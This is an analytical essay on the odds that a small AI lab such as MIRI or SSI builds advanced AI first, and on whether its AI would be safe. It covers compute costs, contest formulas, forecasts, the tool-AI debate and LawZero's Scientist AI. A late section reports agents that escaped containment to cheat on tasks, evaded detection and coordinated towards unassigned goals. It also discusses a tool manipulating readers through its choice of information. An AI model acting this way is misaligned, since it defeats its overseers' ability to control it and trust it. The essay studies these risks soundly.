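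Karnofsky was also troubled by a 2009 theft of $118,803, or 22% of that year's budget. Muehlhauser said that two former employees had taken the money, that the institute had won court judgments against both, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts regularly.

Muehlhauser said that when he started at the institute as an intern in April 2011, he felt uncomfortable suggesting that anyone donate to it. Since that September, the institute had acquired a strategic plan, a donor database, monthly progress reports and proper tracking of its spending, and it expected to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He said that many of these improvements came straight from a beginner's guide to running a charity, and he thought they showed that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of organisation.

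Failing a basic test should usually change an estimate more than passing one. Suppose 90% of the organisations capable of a great project keep their accounts in order, compared with 60% of the others. Good accounts then multiply the odds that an organisation is capable by 1.5, while bad accounts divide them by four. By 2012 Muehlhauser had removed several reasons to think the institute would fail, but its database and progress reports were only weak evidence that it would build advanced AI before anyone else.

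His explanation for the lack of research was that a proper team would need at least a few million dollars a year. People could later check this claim, because MIRI got the money. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, at least ten times its budget for 2009 (MIRI, 2024). Since 2017 it had been pursuing a new research programme, looking for a way to build AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by the usual methods.

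In December 2019 MIRI felt it was making "steady progress", though the concrete results were disappointing. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He did not know whether the fault lay in the team's work, the theory behind it or the difficulty of the problem. MIRI kept most of this research private, so outsiders could not judge it. The case shows that an organisation's own sense of progress may be weak evidence, even when its leaders are candid.

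One of Karnofsky's complaints in 2012 was that he had seen no admission that the institute had fallen short, or explanation of what it would change. Soares later admitted that it had fallen short, without any obvious pressure to do so. That is a good reason to trust what MIRI says about itself, but also a reason to lower the estimate of its success.

### What MIRI's people have said about the odds

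MIRI's staff have often described the odds in words, and have often been describing humanity's chances instead of their own organisation's.

| Date | Who | Estimate | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Yudkowsky, before MIRI existed | At most 30%, "probably less" | Humanity's survival |
| 2013 | Yudkowsky | "Medium", with no detailed explanation | MIRI |
| 2013 | Shulman | Small to medium | The whole effort to reduce AI risk making an enormous difference |
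| 2013 | Shulman | Well below 10% | MIRI averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen |
| 2016 | Soares | "Higher than 1%" | MIRI ensuring that the first AGI designs are easy to align |
| 2016 | Soares | Fairly low, and very uncertain | Humanity |
| December 2020 | Soares | Too little hope to continue as the main effort | MIRI's research programme from 2017 |
| January 2024 | MIRI | Success "very unlikely" | The alignment field making progress in time to prevent extinction |
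| December 2024 | MIRI | Catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspend frontier research | Humanity |

Only Shulman and Soares put figures on MIRI's own success. Shulman's is an upper limit on the chance that MIRI averts a catastrophe, while Soares's is a lower limit on the chance that it makes other people's designs easier to align, so the two do not conflict. Soares thought the word "medium" came from old discussions about whether tiny probabilities can justify large efforts, in which Yudkowsky contrasted lottery-like odds with odds of 1% or 10%. Shulman had taken it to mean something like 10%. Two people could therefore argue over the word without disagreeing about the organisation, if one meant 1% and the other heard 10%. However, Salamon's recollection suggests that Yudkowsky had something above 1% in mind.

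Alongside his 1999 estimate, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to go far beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) before 2015. Neither event happened by the date he gave. These misses are evidence about his early forecasting, though he was about 20 at the time and later rejected much of what he had believed.

MIRI's strategy changed even more than its stated odds. MIRI (2024) says that its founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on building a community from about 2006 to 2012, on mathematical theory from 2013, and on the programme that failed from 2017. In 2023 it made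 policy and public communication its priorities, and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this plan was also very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other it knew of.

MIRI's current position, set out in December 2024, is much the same. It still supports some alignment research, but its new focus is warning policymakers and the public (MIRI, 2024). Because MIRI wants everyone to stop building such systems, its P(first) is now close to zero by choice.

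This is only weak evidence that the sceptics were right about the probability in 2013, because if MIRI really had a 10% chance, it would still have failed nine times in ten. The record is more informative about the reasons for the optimism. Yudkowsky had argued that funding researchers to work directly on a neglected problem should bring progress. MIRI did this for years and concluded that progress had been much too slow. One reader of the January 2024 update objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them starting from similar assumptions, so their failures were little evidence of whether somebody else could solve it. That is a reasonable defence of the field, but it does not support the claim that MIRI was an exception.

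### A checklist

A forecaster should check whether several pieces of evidence for a lab have the same cause before combining them. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance of being first, and a famous founder, eager investors and admiring press coverage would each double its odds on its own. If the three are independent, the lab's chance rises to about 7.5%. If the investors and journalists are there only because the founder is famous, the three together only double the odds, and its chance rises to about 2%. This matters for SSI, which by July 2026 had a famous founder and a great deal of money, but no product that outsiders could test.

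The sizes in the table are rough judgements. Some items bear on whether a lab will be first and others on whether its AI would be safe, so a separate tally for each question is useful.

| What to look for | Which way it moves the estimate |
|---|---|
| The lab reaches difficult goals that it published in advance, and outsiders judge the results | Up, and strongly if larger labs tried and failed |
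| Researchers at rival labs adopt its methods | Up, because they have little reason to flatter it |
| The founder has succeeded before | Up a little; more if the earlier task was as hard and needed the same skills |
| Investors pay a high price for shares | Up a little, mainly because the money buys computers and staff |
| The founder is very confident | No change |
| The lab reports steady progress but shows no results | Hardly any change |
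| Staff spend most of their time on something other than the stated goal | Down, unless the lab can say what the other work is for and when it will end |
| Money goes missing, or nobody can say how the lab spends it | Down sharply |
| Accounts and management are in order | Up very slightly |
| The lab admits that its main programme has failed | Down for success, but up for the reliability of its later statements |
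| The founder's opinions on many separate questions all favour the lab | Down, if the estimate relies on those opinions; replace some of them with outsiders' answers and calculate it again |
| The lab refuses every test that critics propose and offers none of its own | Down, though less if it has a specific reason for secrecy |

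## Can a small laboratory be first when computing power matters so much?

A highly competent lab can still lose to a rival with a hundred times as many chips. P(first), the lab's chance of winning the race, therefore depends on how far good ideas can make up for a shortage of computing power. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011.

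### A few insights or thousands?

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to spend millions on tools that help its staff build better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can outcompete most industries. He asked what could convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

In Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson gives Douglas Engelbart as the nearest real case he knew. Engelbart explained in 1962 how people could use computers to improve computers, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals a working mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a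 few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. A better mouse helps an engineer a little without improving the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer. He expected a small team to build such an AI in private by combining a few deep insights of its own with published research. In 2011 he guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough. One of his reasons was that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, so the brain's design cannot be very complicated.

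Hanson replied by comparing a mind to New York. Someone could plan a city with better streets and pipes in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's strength comes from the huge number of people already doing things in it. He argued that an AI would also need a vast stock of knowledge and skills, which a small team could hardly produce alone. He still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance, and was glad that somebody was working on it.

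Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Small groups have changed the whole field with one idea and modest equipment. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to describe in a few pages, and Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that no experiment in the original paper used more than 64 chips. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that Sutskever built with two colleagues in Toronto, ran on two chips.

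But a transformer can do almost nothing until it has learned from an enormous amount of text, and that takes an enormous number of chips. The genome argument leaves out the need for this training, since a newborn's brain also has years of learning ahead of it. Hanson was right that content would matter so much but wrong about how AI would get it. He admired Cyc, whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, whereas today's systems learn it from data.

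Hanson also expected ideas to leak, which would keep any leader from getting far ahead. The transformer, for example, spread because its inventors published it. Labs have since become more secretive. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about why people learn from so few examples, but could not discuss them freely. Secrecy would help a small lab keep a discovery to itself, but it also helps large labs protect theirs.

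### Can a small lab recognise its best idea?

Patel asked Sutskever how SSI, without the computing power of a frontier lab, would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. The transformer became standard only after researchers confirmed that it worked at larger and larger scales.

Suppose one of the 50 ideas makes large models ten times as efficient but improves small ones by only 20%, and the other 49 do nothing. If chance typically moves a small test's result by 20 percentage points, about eight of the useless ideas will appear to improve small models by at least 20%. A lab that can afford large tests of the ten ideas that did best in small tests will probably find the good one, but a lab that can afford only one large test will probably choose wrongly. If the good idea makes small models ten times as efficient too, a few small tests are enough to find it, and a small lab has little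 disadvantage at this stage.

Sutskever thought SSI had enough computing power to convince itself and others that its approach was right, because a lab doing something different does not need to run the largest possible experiment. He agreed that having much more computing power helps a lab build the best system, especially when everyone uses the same methods. So his argument gives more reason to think a small lab could discover an important idea than to think it could be first to build advanced AI with it.

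### What the frontier costs

The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts data up to July 2026 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027, with hardware making up 47–67% of development costs and research staff 29–49%. A few new labs could pay for a run of that size.

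A small lab would struggle more with the work before the final training run than with the run itself. Denain and Wu explain that this work involves a long series of experiments, including models that the company never releases. A lab that wants to be first has to pay for its own failed experiments, while a follower can save money by copying what worked for the leader.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

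| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about 17-fold in two years. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. At that rate, it spends in about two months as much as SSI has reportedly raised in total.

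Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five companies together used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, so a small lab with enough money can rent some of the rest. This may get harder. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

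A small lab that rents chips may be renting them from a competitor. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Google and Meta run their own frontier labs. Reflection AI, a new American lab, pays $150 million a month to use part of a data centre belonging to SpaceX, whose AI division is in the table above. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026) puts Reflection's total funding at about $4.6 billion, which would cover the rent for about two and a half years if the lab paid for nothing else.

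More computing power does not guarantee a better model. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but in November 2026 their best models were level on Epoch AI's capabilities index, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and was still trying to catch up. Talent and good decisions can evidently make up for a modest disadvantage. But the five labs compared differed in computing power by less than a factor of three, so they provide little evidence on whether talent and good decisions could make up for a hundredfold disadvantage.

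Anthropic's history is more encouraging for small labs, since it was one in 2021. It caught up by raising a lot of money and renting a lot of computing power. A forecaster should allow for the same possibility with SSI, because a small lab may grow large before it becomes the first to build safe AI.

### How far behind are the other small labs?

The former OpenAI executive Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Its first model, Inkling, came thirteenth of about 100 models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of abilities such as reasoning and coding. Inkling scores about 25 on the index's current scale. The Tribune reported that Inkling 2 Small, which the company announced in November 2026, scored 31. Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 in October, when the fifth-best model scored 54, according to FutureSearch.

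Both labs are well behind, though an index score does not convert directly into months. Inkling 2 Small is a small model, so its score may understate what the company could build. Thinking Machines has improved between releases, but so have its rivals.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, is closer to the leaders. In May 2026, Epoch AI described models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". Yet China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

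This is strong evidence that followers can cheaply match what leaders did some months ago, but much weaker evidence that they can overtake them. A follower knows the goal is possible, can read what the leader has published, and can train on answers from the leader's models, but none of this helps with a step nobody has taken yet.

For most new labs, there is nothing to measure. Singh reported that of the 29 The Economist counted, fewer than 35% had released a commercial product and only slightly more than half had published any code.

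### Models that nobody else can rent

A small lab can now buy access to OpenAI and Anthropic models that write software and run experiments, so a lab with 50 employees can do far more than 50 people could in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million copies of a frontier model working at once. By that estimate, a lab with one-thousandth of those chips could run at least 33,000 copies.

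When AI systems do the research, a small laboratory is held back less by the size of its staff and more by its supply of chips, because those systems need chips to run. A frontier lab with 100 times the computing power can run 100 times as many copies of the same system.

The frontier labs also have better models than the ones they sell. OpenAI used one on the Navier–Stokes problem, and Anthropic had its Mythos model before the public could use it. A developer can use a new model to help develop the next one while outsiders are still renting the old one. The volume of code written at Anthropic was rising exponentially in October 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #190*. Lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress, but they show that these companies use AI heavily in their own work.

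How much this matters depends on the delay. If a lab releases each model a month after finishing it and the new model makes research 10% faster, outsiders lose very little. If the delay is six months and research has become three times as fast, the frontier lab does a year and a half's work before anyone else can use the model. A small lab could avoid the problem by developing a strong research model of its own, but it would already have to be near the frontier to do that.

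### SSI's resources and record

SSI has more money than most new labs but fewer people than its rivals. It had about 20 employees in early 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than 1,000. By the autumn of 2026 it had about 50, and FutureSearch could identify only two of them as former senior employees of the three biggest labs. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever refused. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's founders, left to join Meta, and Sutskever became chief executive.

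Ilya Sutskever has told associates that he found a "different mountain to climb" from the methods he used at OpenAI, according to JNS. If he is right, comparing SSI's budget with OpenAI's may be misleading. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he also argued that even for ordinary research, the gap is smaller than the budgets suggest. SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview. Its rivals had raised far more, but they used much of their computing power to answer customers' requests, and many of their staff worked on products and sales.

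Public figures allow a rough check of this argument. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, and about half of its computing power went to research and development. If SSI spent $1 billion that year, all on computing for research, OpenAI spent 16 times as much in total but only about eight times as much on research. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments, which would reduce the gap to five- or sixfold. Sutskever added that rivals divide their research among many projects. If OpenAI split that $5–6 billion equally among five projects, each would get about as much as SSI's single project.

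Sutskever had a good point, but it leaves out two advantages of large labs. They can move their computing power to whichever project starts to work, and the customers who use so much of that power also pay for more of it. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 goes to research and development, that is $25 billion in one year. If SSI spent all of its reported $8 billion over two years, it would spend $4 billion a year, less than a sixth as much.

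SSI expects its July 2026 deal with Nvidia to increase its computing power tenfold, which would narrow the gap. The increase depends on investment from Nvidia and access to its new Vera Rubin systems, according to the announcement by NVIDIA (2026). Neither company disclosed the sum invested. Verdict attributes the usual figure of $5 billion to Bloomberg, and SSI's reported total of $8 billion depends on that figure. The $32 billion valuation dates from 2025.

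Nvidia invested after what it called "rare access" to SSI's research, so its opinion is better evidence than that of an investor who hasn't seen the research. However, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia had credited SSI with significant research milestones, and the announcement mentions none. Nvidia also invested in Thinking Machines and, in a separately announced partnership, agreed with it to deploy at least a gigawatt of the same Vera Rubin systems. A chipmaker profits from selling to every competitor, so it doesn't need to pick the winner.

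A month later, Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, said that the company would launch its first model within days, Globes reported on 26 August. A researcher in Toronto described using an anonymous company's model that seemed to remember everything he had written in 15 years. Commentators inferred that the model was SSI's and that it keeps learning as it reads. This would be a major advance if true, but the researcher had not named SSI, and SSI neither commented nor launched a model.

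By 14 November 2026, SSI had existed for 29 months without releasing a model, product, research paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026). The silence should lower the estimate only slightly, because SSI had always said it would avoid product cycles. If a lab on course to be first would stay silent 80% of the time, and any other lab with the same policy 90% of the time, the silence reduces the odds by about a ninth. But without a paper or demonstration, outsiders have no evidence of success to weigh against SSI's disadvantage in computing power.

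SSI's plan may change too. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said SSI might change course if the work took a long time, or because it is useful for people to see powerful AI at work. He expected a gradual release even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence. If SSI starts serving customers, it will take on some of the costs that he said were holding back its rivals' research.

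### A formula for the contest

Economists often describe contests with a simple formula:

P(first) = xʳ ÷ Σxʳ

Here x is the lab's resources, Σxʳ is the sum of xʳ over all competitors, including the lab, and r measures the returns to scale. If r is 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of resources is one ticket. If r is below 1, extra resources bring diminishing returns, perhaps because large teams duplicate work. If r is above 1, big competitors have an advantage out of proportion to their size, which could happen if the crucial experiments work only at a large scale.

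Suppose a small lab has one unit of resources and five large labs have 100 units each. At r = 1, the small lab's chance is 1 in 501, or 0.2%. At r = 0.5, each large lab counts for 10, the square root of 100, so the small lab's chance is 1 in 51, or 2%. At r = 2, each large lab counts for 100 squared, or 10,000, and the small lab's chance falls to 0.002%.

If the small lab also has a 5% chance of an insight that makes its resources 100 times as effective, its total chance of being first at r = 1 is about 1%. With the insight, it equals each large lab and has a one in six chance of being first, which adds 5% of one in six, or 0.83%. The other 95% of cases add 0.19%, so about four-fifths of the lab's chance depends on an unlikely insight.

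| Returns to scale | Without an insight | With a 5% chance of a hundredfold insight |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2% | 2.7% |
| r = 1 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| r = 2 | 0.002% | 0.8% |

The first column of percentages varies by a factor of 1,000 and the second by a factor of about three. People who disagree strongly about the importance of scale can therefore give similar estimates if they agree about the chance of a large enough insight. That chance is close to what Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about.

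The size of the gain from an insight matters as much as the insight's probability. If the gain is only tenfold, a lab with the insight has a 2% chance at r = 1 and a 0.2% chance at r = 2. Hundredfold gains from a single idea are rare, and a gain on one task may not carry over to the other tasks advanced AI must do.

Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the others, and several suggest corrections to the formula. Insights can leak. If rivals have an even chance of copying the insight before the small lab can use it, the lab's total chance at r = 1 falls from 1% to about 0.6%. Rivals can also have insights of their own. Large labs employ many more researchers, so suppose each of the five has a 20% chance of an equally valuable insight. The small lab's chance then falls to about 0.4%, even if nothing leaks. Unequal access to AI models that do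 research has a smaller effect. If internal models triple the large labs' productivity while rented ones only double the small lab's, its chance without an insight falls from 0.2% to 0.13%.

For SSI, a forecaster could measure x in gigawatts of computing power for research. FutureSearch expects SSI to have 0.29 gigawatts at the end of 2028. OpenAI had about 0.2 at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, although newer chips do more with the same electricity. OpenAI expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, half of it goes to research, and four other labs have as much for research, then SSI's chance is about 4% at r = 0.5, 1% at r = 1 and 0.05% at r = 2. Adding a 5% chance that SSI finds an insight worth twenty times its computing power, which would bring it almost level with each rival, raises the figure at r = 1 to 1.7%.

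These assumptions probably favour SSI. They compare its computing power in 2028 with its rivals' in 2027, and they require the race to last until 2028. If someone builds advanced AI in 2027, SSI will have had little time to use its new chips. On the other hand, some of the five rivals may not keep up with OpenAI, and FutureSearch's estimate of SSI's computing power ranges from 0.06 to 1.09 gigawatts. At r = 1 and without an insight, varying only that figure changes SSI's chance from 0.2% to 3.5%.

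### What forecasters expect

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has published the most detailed estimates for new labs. Its forecasts come from an AI system in which a program guides a language model through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes this kind of system. One forecast is for when each lab will first have a "frontier model". A lab that releases models qualifies if one ranks in the top five on a recognised index, while a secretive lab qualifies if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that its model is good enough.

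| Lab | Computing power, end of 2028 | Money raised by end of 2028 | First frontier model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | 0.29 GW | $12.5 billion | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | $7.6 billion | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW | $8.8 billion | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | $4.5 billion | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
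| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | $6.5 billion | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW | $2.6 billion | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

The last three labs also have famous founders: David Silver, who worked at DeepMind, leads Ineffable; Jeff Dean leads Discovery Loop; and Yann LeCun leads AMI.

None of these dates is a forecast of P(first), since a lab could have the fifth-best model in 2031 and never be first. The early end of each range appears to be the 10th percentile, which would give SSI about a 10% chance of having a frontier model by November 2027. Its chance of building advanced AI first by then must be much lower, since it would also have to overtake everyone else.

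FutureSearch calls the new labs' chances of competing for AGI "obviously low" without giving a number. It expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence by the time any of the new labs has something serious. That claim is stronger than its own forecasts support, because it has predicted superhuman AI for around 2031, the same year as its middle estimate for SSI's first frontier model, and both dates are very uncertain.

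Two of its questions concern what SSI will show the public:

- Will SSI release or announce a model, a product or a public demonstration of its research before 1 January 2027? On 14 November 2026 the answer was 5%.
- What form will SSI's first public release take by 31 December 2028? In November 2026 FutureSearch (2026) gave 38% to no release at all, 29% to a publication or demonstration, and 24% to a model that people can use online or through a developer's interface. Products for businesses, governments or consumers shared the rest.

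The first forecast had been 38% in August, at the time of the launch rumour, so one investor's remark may have changed it a lot. An earlier analysis, FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), also misdated Sutskever's interview with Patel to July 2026. It took place eight months earlier, so his softer line on releases was already public before the Nvidia deal. These mistakes concern releases, and a lab could be first without releasing anything, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

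Prediction market prices are an unreliable check on the chances of very unlikely winners. Suppose a market gives SSI a 2% chance and a trader is sure the right figure is 1%. To bet against SSI, the trader must put up 98 cents to gain 2 cents, and may wait until 2031 for the money. A savings account would pay better, so the price can stay at 2% even if every informed trader thinks it is too high.

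FutureSearch's most useful argument is that a new lab's chances depend on whether current methods keep improving quickly. If they do, the companies with the most chips and the best internal models will probably be first. New labs have a much better chance if progress with those methods stalls and advanced AI requires a different idea. Suppose SSI has a 5% chance of being first if progress stalls and a 0.2% chance if it does not. Its overall chance is then 1.4% if a stall is 25% likely, and about 0.7% if a stall is 10% likely.

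LeCun expects such a stall, and Sutskever is betting on a different approach. The results of 2026 are evidence against both, because the largest labs have kept progressing rapidly and their models now help with the research. A forecaster who gave SSI a few per cent in 2024, when its founder's reputation was the main evidence, should probably give it less now, even after the Nvidia deal.

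## If a careful organisation were first, would its AI be safe?

A lab with excellent intentions can be the first to build advanced AI and still make it unsafe. In 2012 Karnofsky praised the people at the Singularity Institute, which existed to make AI safe, for sincerely wanting to help the world. He also thought that if they built the system they were planning and switched it on, the chance of disaster was above 90%. His estimate puts P(safe | first) below 10% for that group.

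### Ninety per cent, even with a proof

Karnofsky granted the institute nearly everything it hoped for. In his scenario, the staff have built an AI far more intelligent than people and have a formal argument that its goals are Friendly. They believe the argument is airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked it. They then switch the AI on and leave it to reshape the world. He expected this to end badly for four reasons:

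- Mistakes could enter in several places. The proof might be wrong. The programmers might translate their values into mathematics badly, or translate them well and overlook a disastrous consequence. Even with good goals, the AI might have a flawed picture of the world, and the flaw might not show until the AI had greatly changed its surroundings.
- By the institute's own reasoning, a small mistake in any of these places would probably be catastrophic.
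- Complex plans usually fail when people cannot try them out and correct them.
- Nobody could try this plan out first, because the AI would be too powerful to correct.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. The first reason gives four places where a mistake could occur, and he expected others he had not thought of, which can be counted together as a fifth. If the five are independent and equally risky, a 10% chance of success means that each has about a 63% chance of being free of fatal mistakes. If each had a 90% chance, the chance of success would be 59%.

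The hundred experts could all miss a mistake that lies in an assumption they share. If each had an independent 5% chance of spotting a particular mistake, at least one would spot it 99.4% of the time, but their chances aren't independent when they share the assumption that is wrong.

Karnofsky quoted a comment in which Wei Dai made a similar point about cryptography. Researchers prove that a scheme is secure, and later somebody finds an error in the proof or in its definition of security. For example, the definition might assume that attackers see only the encrypted messages, when real attackers can also time the computer that produces them. Dai noted that such mistakes were still occurring after decades of research. He expected a proof about an AI to be harder, and researchers would not have decades to refine their methods. Software can now check a proof for logical errors, but not whether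 people have proved the right thing.

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, agreed that choosing the right thing to prove was most of the work, but objected to Karnofsky's confidence that nobody could choose correctly. He argued that what people want is complicated but finite, because the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas rather than trillions. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many sane experts would miss something. A commenter replied that even a finite problem can defeat experts, citing hackers who had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by combining 14 bugs.

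Yudkowsky also wrote that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for guessing wrong. So he and Karnofsky largely agreed about what made the problem dangerous, but disagreed about how far careful thought could make up for the lack of trials.

### A tool that only gives advice

Karnofsky thought there was a way to have trials after all, using a kind of software he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent works out the best action and carries it out, while a tool only reports that action, its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception from a program with no goal of its own. People could use a very capable tool to study AI safety, and to test a set of goals before giving them to any agent.

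In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, he applied this to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. If programmers had a workable approximation of AIXI, they would have it compute a plan and print it in readable form, ask about the plan's effects, and adjust the goal until the plan looked safe. People would then carry out the plan by other means, and automate more of the process only after many good results.

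Yudkowsky thought the hard problems would all return once somebody tried to write the program. A tool cannot examine every possible plan, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what it is looking for. To find better plans than any person could, it would have to invent new methods. That would require the kind of research people did over 30 years, in mathematics and programming, to find a way of solving any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves.

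The advice might also be impossible to check. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to confirm that the protein will work. The programmers could ask for plans that people understand, but the program would then have to predict how readers will react and choose its words accordingly. A commenter imagined a tool that only gives information but chooses it for its effect, such as a hopeless prognosis that comes true because the sick person despairs.

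Another problem with AIXI was that its goals can refer only to its own inputs, such as camera images, and nobody knew how to make it pursue a goal in the outside world. Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would require mostly the same experts as building a safe agent.

This is a strong reply to the claim that tools made the institute's research useless, but a weaker one to the claim that tools are safer. If reviewers catch 60% of dangerous plans, a tool causes 60% fewer disasters than an agent that produces the same plans, even if the reviewers understand the other plans poorly.

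### How the dispute looks now

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool by default, because almost all the software he knew could run as one. Yudkowsky answered that most software acts without asking. A car applies stability control by itself, because waiting for the driver would defeat the purpose. The first popular chatbots were close to Karnofsky's tools, since they answered questions and left the user to act. Developers then let the same kind of model run programs and operate computers, because customers save much less time if they have to carry out every step themselves.

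The results have included the kind of behaviour that Karnofsky hoped tools would avoid. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them.

Karnofsky also assumed that programmers could separate the step that scores possible actions from the step that carries them out. A language model has no such separate step. It can write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

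He was right, however, that developers would learn by experiment. They have improved their models' behaviour over many releases without a theory of Friendliness. That is much better than the untested launch he feared in 2012, although all their experience is with systems that people can still switch off.

### LawZero and the "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is trying to build something close to Karnofsky's tool. He launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*, November 2026). In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million, which LawZero (2026) said would pay for more researchers and computing power. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

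*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory. Software first labels the training data, so that "the drug works" becomes "this author wrote that the drug works". Direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs remain plain statements. A model called the Predictor then learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given this evidence. Separate code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release an answer or take an action.

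The main safeguard is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn to flatter them, because flattery is rewarded. The Predictor is rewarded only for explaining a fixed set of data, so it has no such incentive to influence people.

As a second safeguard, a guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose those risks are 0.5% and 0.1%. Answering multiplies the odds by about five, so the system withholds the answer if the operators allow at most a threefold increase.

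Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all the possible Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training data, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the limit is 100% and the theorem gives no reassurance.

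They argue that R is small because a serious disaster would require many wrong answers that fit together. If a disaster requires 20 particular safety checks to fail, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that all 20 fail is 1 in 10²⁰. But a blind spot that affected every check could make them fail together. They argue that C is small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. They have not measured R or C, and have yet to provide a complete method for labelling the data.

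The theorem also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. An organisation could satisfy all of the theorem's conditions and still cause a disaster in one of these ways.

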